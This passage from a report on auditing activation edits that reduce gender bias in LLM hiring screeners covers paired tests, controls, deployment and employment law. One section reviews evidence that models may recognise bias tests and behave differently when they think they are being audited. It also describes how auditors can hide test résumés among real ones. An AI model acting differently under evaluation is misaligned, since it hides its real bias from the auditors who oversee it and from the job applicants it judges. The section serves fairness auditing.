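$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 - 0.01^2)}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

### Testing each occupation

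A pooled average can also make a helpful edit look harmful, because opposite gaps cancel out. If a screener favours men by 5 points for mechanics and women by 5 points for nurses, the average gap over equal numbers of each is zero. An edit that removes only the gap for nurses raises the average to 2.5 points, even though it has removed half of the bias.

An auditor might instead ignore the signs and average the sizes of the gaps, which gives 5 before the edit and 2.5 after it. Chance produces small gaps even in a fair model, so this average is never quite zero. With 100 pairs per occupation and different decisions within 5% of pairs, a fair model would score about 1.8 points. The auditor can estimate this baseline by repeatedly swapping the gender labels at random within pairs and recalculating the average.

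Requiring every occupation to pass an equivalence test is stricter. A fair model with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten occupations has an 11% chance of passing in all of them. To have about an 80% chance of passing in all ten, it needs a 98% chance in each, which takes about 2,000 pairs per occupation, or 20,000 in total. Each model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* judged more than twice that many.

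An audit should include occupations that differ in how candidates are judged as well as in their share of women. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* describes 36,880 applications to human employers in the United States. Gaps between white men and other groups were smaller in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certificates or background checks. If models behave similarly, an audit limited to jobs with clear formal requirements would underestimate the bias.

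### Comparing the edit with a good prompt

The fairest comparison tests four versions of the screener: one with no mitigation, one with an anti-bias prompt, one with the edit, and one with both. The developer should choose the prompt from several candidates, using résumés that are not in the final test, and spend as much effort on the prompt as on tuning the edit. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment did not test the edit alone.

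The choice of mitigation has to be made separately for each model. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded texts labelled with the names of different AI models. The texts all came from the same model, but the agents gave higher scores to those labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

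### Ruling out general disturbance

An edit can also narrow a gap by disrupting the model. For example, an edit that made the screener accept everyone would reduce the gap to zero. To check for this, the auditor can apply the same kind of edit along random directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, each scaled to the same length as the vector being tested.

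Giving the random edits the same length as the gender edit isn't quite enough, because models react more strongly to some directions than to others. A better method, used by Sadeghi and Becker, is to adjust each random edit until it has the same side effect on neutral text as the gender edit. Suppose the original gap is 6 points and the gender edit reduces it to 1. If the random edits leave it between 5 and 6, the choice of direction matters. If they reduce it to 2, most of the improvement comes from disturbing the model.

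The edit might also act on the form of the answer instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steering had an average effect of 4.9 standardised units with the original answer format, but no effect on average with a reversed one. An auditor could repeat part of the hiring test with "A" for interview and "B" for reject, then with the letters swapped, and check that the gap stays small both times.

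### Unfamiliar employers, names and cues

A developer should set aside some employers, job advertisements and names before computing the gender direction or choosing any settings, and use them only in the final test. Otherwise a good result may show only that the edit works on the material used to build it.

Small changes in wording can expose bias that a standard question misses. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) rewrote 385 questions designed to provoke biased answers, for example by calling them hypothetical or reversing the order of the groups. Across six models, the new versions produced 5% to 26% more biased responses. GPT-4o-mini declined to answer when asked whether men or women are lazier, but chose men when the question followed a sentence about how both are portrayed. The added sentence may not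 be entirely neutral, so part of the increase could come from a change in the question's meaning.

The test should also include résumés without names. Chen and Xiao varied how clearly a résumé's additional information suggested the candidate's ethnic background. All of their models identified the background every time from the clearest cues, but only 9% to 69% of the time from the faintest. A similar test for gender could compare résumés that mention captaining a women's football team with résumés that mention captaining a men's team, then use subtler cues, such as the writing style that revealed gender in the PNAS audit.

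Chen and Xiao's models could infer ethnic background, but any common effect on their suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao caution that their hiring measures were too coarse to isolate small effects.

### Putting the edited component back

If an edit reduces bias by removing gender information, restoring that information should bring the bias back. This test cannot confirm this explanation when the edit changed only one direction at one layer, because undoing the change recreates the original model, and the bias would return regardless of why the edit worked.

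The test is more informative when the mitigation changes several things. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together at every layer. An auditor could restore the gender component and keep the race edit. If the gender gap returns and the racial gap stays closed, the two corrections act separately. Restoring the gender component a few layers at a time would show which layers matter most.

Another version runs the woman's copy of a résumé but replaces its gender component with the one from the man's copy. If the decision often changes to the one the man received, that component carries much of the effect of gender. As a control, the auditor also swaps a random component that causes an equally large disturbance. If the decision doesn't change when the gender component is swapped, the model may be using gender information that lies along other directions.

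### Whether models behave differently in a bias test

These evaluations assume that a model treats test résumés like real ones. For gender, the most direct evidence on this assumption comes from Gao and Kreiss, who asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it was worded as an instruction, as bias tests often are.

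Models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts looked more like a bias test. The change in pronoun choices averaged about 0.5 for most models, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Slightly rewording two published bias tests also shifted their results and sometimes reversed them.

The models may have learned that texts about gender bias tend to use neutral pronouns. Gao and Kreiss say this simpler explanation is enough, so the result doesn't establish that the models knew they were taking a test. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the task, and the study didn't cover occupations or hiring.

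Other studies suggest that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished the two kinds of prompt better than chance in all six open models examined, including two versions of OLMo 3. But a model may recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% between the two settings for only five of 25 models, and another in which openly mentioning the test had little effect on behaviour.

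There is good evidence that the wording of a bias test affects its result, but no direct evidence that models show less hiring bias when they detect an audit. The bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details fits either explanation. An auditor can reduce the risk of detection by sending test résumés through the product's normal system, mixed with ordinary ones. The auditor can also repeat some of the résumé pairs with a line stating that this is a fairness test. If the gap shrinks, the main result may understate the bias in normal use.

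An auditor can also measure how easily a model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide a tool for this in *EvalDetectBench*, but they found that the same question can get one model to identify tests reliably while another does no better than chance.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify claims about the inside of a model by the kind of evidence they need:

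- **Association:** a probe can read gender from an activation. This supports "gender is readable here" but not "the model uses gender here".
- **Intervention:** changing the activation changes the average gap in hiring decisions. This supports "this edit reduces the gap under the tested conditions".
- **Counterfactual:** a particular candidate would have got a different decision if one internal component had been different. This requires an account of what else in the model stays fixed.

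On this view, a successful edit identifies one way to control the bias. It doesn't prove that the edited direction is the only source of the bias, or that the model needs that direction to produce it, because other parts of the model might be able to produce it too.

If the screener always gives the same answer to the same input, a paired test shows directly what it would have decided about the same résumé under another name. But the test measures the effect of the name, not of gender alone, and it doesn't reveal which component was responsible.

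Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure is rough because language models classified the claims, and the share they marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Words such as "encodes" and "controls" caused much of the difficulty because some researchers use them loosely and others precisely.

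The table gives the minimum evidence for claims that a developer might make about an edit.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "Gender is readable from this layer" | A probe that beats a suitable baseline on new texts |
| "The edit reduces gender bias in these decisions" | The same pairs before and after the edit, with a confidence interval for the change |
| "It works by changing gender information" | Little effect from random directions with equal side effects, and a return of the bias when the gender component alone is restored |
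| "It is better than prompting" | A comparison with the best of several prompts, chosen on separate résumés |
| "Women and men get equal treatment, to within 2 points" | A 90% confidence interval inside ±2 points in every occupation covered |
| "It will work for other employers" | The same result with employers, advertisements, names and indirect cues that played no part in building the edit |
| "The screener still works" | Similar acceptance rates, correct rejection of unqualified candidates, and tests for side effects |
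| "The model's stories have a fair mix of genders" | A defended target, and enough stories per occupation to compare with it |
| "This direction is the source of the bias" | Evidence that the bias depends on it in individual cases, and tests that rule out other routes |

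## What stands between a successful experiment and use in a product?

Suppose an employer wants to screen job applications with an edited model like the ones in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Companies that sell closed models rarely give customers access to the activations, so unless such a company makes the edit itself, the employer has to run a model with published weights or buy a screener from a vendor that runs one.

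### Building the edit and keeping it working

A gender direction and its midpoint are specific to one model, so the employer has to recompute both for the model it chooses, preferably from texts that resemble its own applications.

The edit takes very little computing. One layer of a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 400 million operations per token, and moving an activation of 4,096 numbers to a midpoint adds about 16,000 operations. Adding the edit to the serving software, which runs the model for many users at once, is harder. If an edit changes only the output of one weight matrix, the employer can build it into that matrix and run the model as usual. Karvonen and Marks edited the whole activation after each layer. Part of that activation comes from earlier layers without passing through the layer's weights, so the software needs an extra step after every layer.

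Other shortcuts in the software can interfere with the edit. Many companies round a model's weights to save memory, which shifts the activations slightly, so the employer should measure the midpoint on the rounded version. Serving software often stores its calculations for text that many prompts share, such as a job description. If it stored them before someone switched the edit on, the model would keep using unedited activations for that text.

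A new release of the model or further training can move the gender direction, and the employer then has to find it and test the edit again. Finding the direction is quick, since Karvonen and Marks needed only 116 short scenarios. Testing takes longer, because evaluating four versions of the screener on 2,000 pairs of résumés for each of ten occupations requires 160,000 runs of the model.

### One setting for every situation

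Researchers can adjust an edit for each test, but an employer can't retune it for every job advertisement. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each steering method and model, using separate questions, and kept it fixed from then on. The questions had two possible answers and covered behaviours such as flattery, invented facts and refusing requests. To succeed, a method has to pass three gates:

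1. Control: on ordinary questions, the average probability of the desired answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary too much.
2. Retained usefulness: average accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 points.
3. Robustness: under the most damaging of six changes, the desired answer must keep at least 80% of the probability it had on ordinary questions.

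The six changes were computing the vector from a tenth of the data, giving the model a role, telling it to take a particular stance, replacing the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters.

Only the refusal questions had results for all six changes, and only for two methods, CAA and ITI. CAA again adds a difference of averages, while this version of ITI shifts the model's internal representations along a direction from a linear classifier.

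| Model | Method | Probability of desired answer, before and after | Change in general accuracy (points) | Lowest share of probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CAA | 0.65, 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | ITI | 0.65, 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | CAA | 0.67, 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | ITI | 0.67, 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62, 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
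| Qwen2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62, 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42, 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42, 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three. CAA passed the usefulness gate in every model, while ITI passed it in none. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a classifier's direction is often a poor one for steering a model, although the two methods were also applied at different strengths.

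The robustness results are less informative. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed, even though its probability of the desired answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing. It kept a large share of its original score because that score was already close to chance. Base64 encoding produced the lowest or joint-lowest score in all eight cases, and seven would have passed without it. The comparison doesn't include unedited models under the same changes, so the Base64 scores may be low because the models couldn't read the encoded questions.

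Ding and colleagues did not test edits that move activations to a midpoint, and none of their tasks concerned gender bias. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the hiring edit would still work in new conditions, but an employer could use their procedure to test it. The employer would set the direction, midpoint and layers once, then change the job advertisement, answer format and language without adjusting those settings.

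### Has anyone put such an edit into a product?

No developer or hiring vendor appears to have said publicly that it uses an activation edit to reduce gender bias in a product. The closest public example is from May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let people talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge. This showed that a company can serve an edited model to the public, but it did not show whether such an edit can make decisions fairer.

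Some vendors may use these edits without saying so, since hiring laws don't generally require them to disclose such details. To check a vendor's claim about an edit, a buyer would need to know the model version, the texts used to find the direction, the layers edited, and the results for each occupation before and after the edit.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of sex discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one sex without enough justification. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes three steps in a disparate-impact case:

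1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A gender edit mainly addresses disparate treatment. A screener that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment could pass every paired test and still reject more women than men, because more women take time off to care for children. An edit could still matter at the third step. If an edited model selected candidates equally well with a smaller disparity, an applicant could argue that the employer should have used it.

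### The four-fifths rule

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate}}$$

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The table applies this four-fifths rule to models from Karvonen and Marks's experiment, where they favoured women. The rates for Mistral Small are approximate.

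| Model | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small with Meta details | 43.4% | 36.6% | 0.84 |
| Same, edited | 34.2% | 31.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o told to accept the top 10%, with one anti-bias instruction | 35% | 22% | 0.63 |

Mistral Small would have passed without the edit, despite a gap of nearly 7 points between identical résumés. The rule is also much stricter when an employer selects a small share of applicants. A 2-point gap gives a ratio of 0.94 if the selection rates are 31% and 29%, but 0.67 if they are 6% and 4%.

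### Federal enforcement in 2026

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been applying disparate impact unconstitutionally. The office argued that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Under its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department presented the opinion as carrying out an earlier executive order against disparate-impact liability.

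The opinion guides federal agencies, but it doesn't bind the courts or repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. In a response summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

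The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

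### City, state and European rules

New York City uses the same ratio. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that relies substantially on an automated hiring tool needs an independent audit from the past year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no passing score, so a ratio of 0.63 wouldn't in itself violate it, but an applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

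Since October 2025, California regulations have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and the quality and results of their anti-bias testing can count in a legal claim or defence. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also require many businesses to notify applicants if an automated system largely replaces human judgement in hiring. Applicants will be able to ask how the system reached its decision and, in some cases, opt out.

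Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and relies mainly on disclosure. From January 1, 2027, employers must tell applicants when an AI system materially influences a decision, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*). Applicants can also request a human review, which employers must offer where commercially reasonable. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

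The Colorado law also requires developers to notify employers of updates likely to materially affect a system's outputs, including changes to model parameters and default settings. Adding, removing or retuning a gender edit would probably require notice.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check data for bias, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and inform applicants.

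Those duties were originally due in August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment. EU law already prohibits direct and indirect sex discrimination in hiring.

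The amendments also give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help audits for ethnic bias more than audits for gender bias, because EU data protection law gives special protection to data about a person's ethnicity but not their sex.

### What an audit of outcomes can miss

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements. One edit makes the model screening them ignore gender, and it selects exactly those 90 people. Another edit raises women's scores until 50 women pass, the same number as men.

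| Edit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Raises women's scores | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The second edit produces the better ratio, but it makes the model treat a woman and a man with the same résumé differently. An auditor who sees only the selection rates can't tell whether an edit removed a preference or added one, but could find out by testing the model on pairs of résumés that differ only in gender.

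Opposite biases can cancel out in a pooled impact ratio, just as they can in an average gap. For example, a ratio of 0.70 against women in one occupation and 0.70 against men in another can give an overall ratio of 1.00, which indicates parity.

An annual audit also can't detect failures that happen after it. A software update could stop the edit from running the next day, and the screener would still produce plausible answers. The employer could catch this by recording whether each edited activation reaches its midpoint and by rerunning a fixed set of paired résumés after every update.

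### Does the edit remove sex from the decision or use it?

A midpoint edit can be seen as removing sex from the decision, because the program applies the same formula to everyone and doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. If the edit works, a woman and a man with the same résumé are more likely to get the same answer. On this view, the edit is like deleting names from applications, except that it also acts on less obvious signals of sex.

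In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or otherwise altering the results, on the basis of sex. A critic could argue that the edit makes this kind of adjustment inside the model, because the developer needed gender-labeled texts to find the direction, and the size and sign of the correction depend on the gender that the model detects.

The employer's purpose also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It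 cites an appeals court decision that extended the reasoning in *Ricci* from race to sex.

But the Court in *Ricci* also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Settling on an edit before any applications arrive is closer to that kind of design than adjusting it after seeing who passed, which resembles discarding a test's results. The most defensible edit is therefore one the developer chooses using paired tests, with no target for the share of women. Tuning an edit until equal shares of women and men get interviews is much riskier. No court appears to have ruled on either approach.

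An employer that deliberately favours an underrepresented sex now has less legal protection. The EEOC has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and from July 6, 2026 employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). This doesn't overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. One of them, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), upheld the promotion of a woman under such a plan.

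### Who is responsible, the developer or the employer?

One could hold the developer responsible because only the developer can inspect the activations, change the edit and test it across many occupations. An employer that buys a finished screener sees only its answers. But the employer chooses the jobs, the wording of the prompt and the number of people to interview, which is a reason to hold the employer responsible. Karvonen and Marks brought bias back by changing such details, and a developer can't test every combination in advance.

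American law puts responsibility for hiring primarily on the employer, but a vendor may share it. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a discrimination lawsuit to proceed against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers using the software.

Colorado law requires developers to explain a system's known limitations and how to monitor it, and employers to keep records for three years after each decision. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that liability depends on the system's intended use. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the law voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one side's own discriminatory acts to the other.

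If an employer edits an open model itself, its legal duties depend on where it operates. In Colorado, a company that builds a system only for internal use doesn't count as a developer, so the employer has only the duties of a user. In the EU, an employer that puts its own screening system into service under its own name is the system's provider, and from December 2027 it will have the provider's duties as well as the employer's. An employer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system can also become its provider, so editing a purchased screener to reduce gender bias could make the employer responsible for documenting and assessing the whole system.
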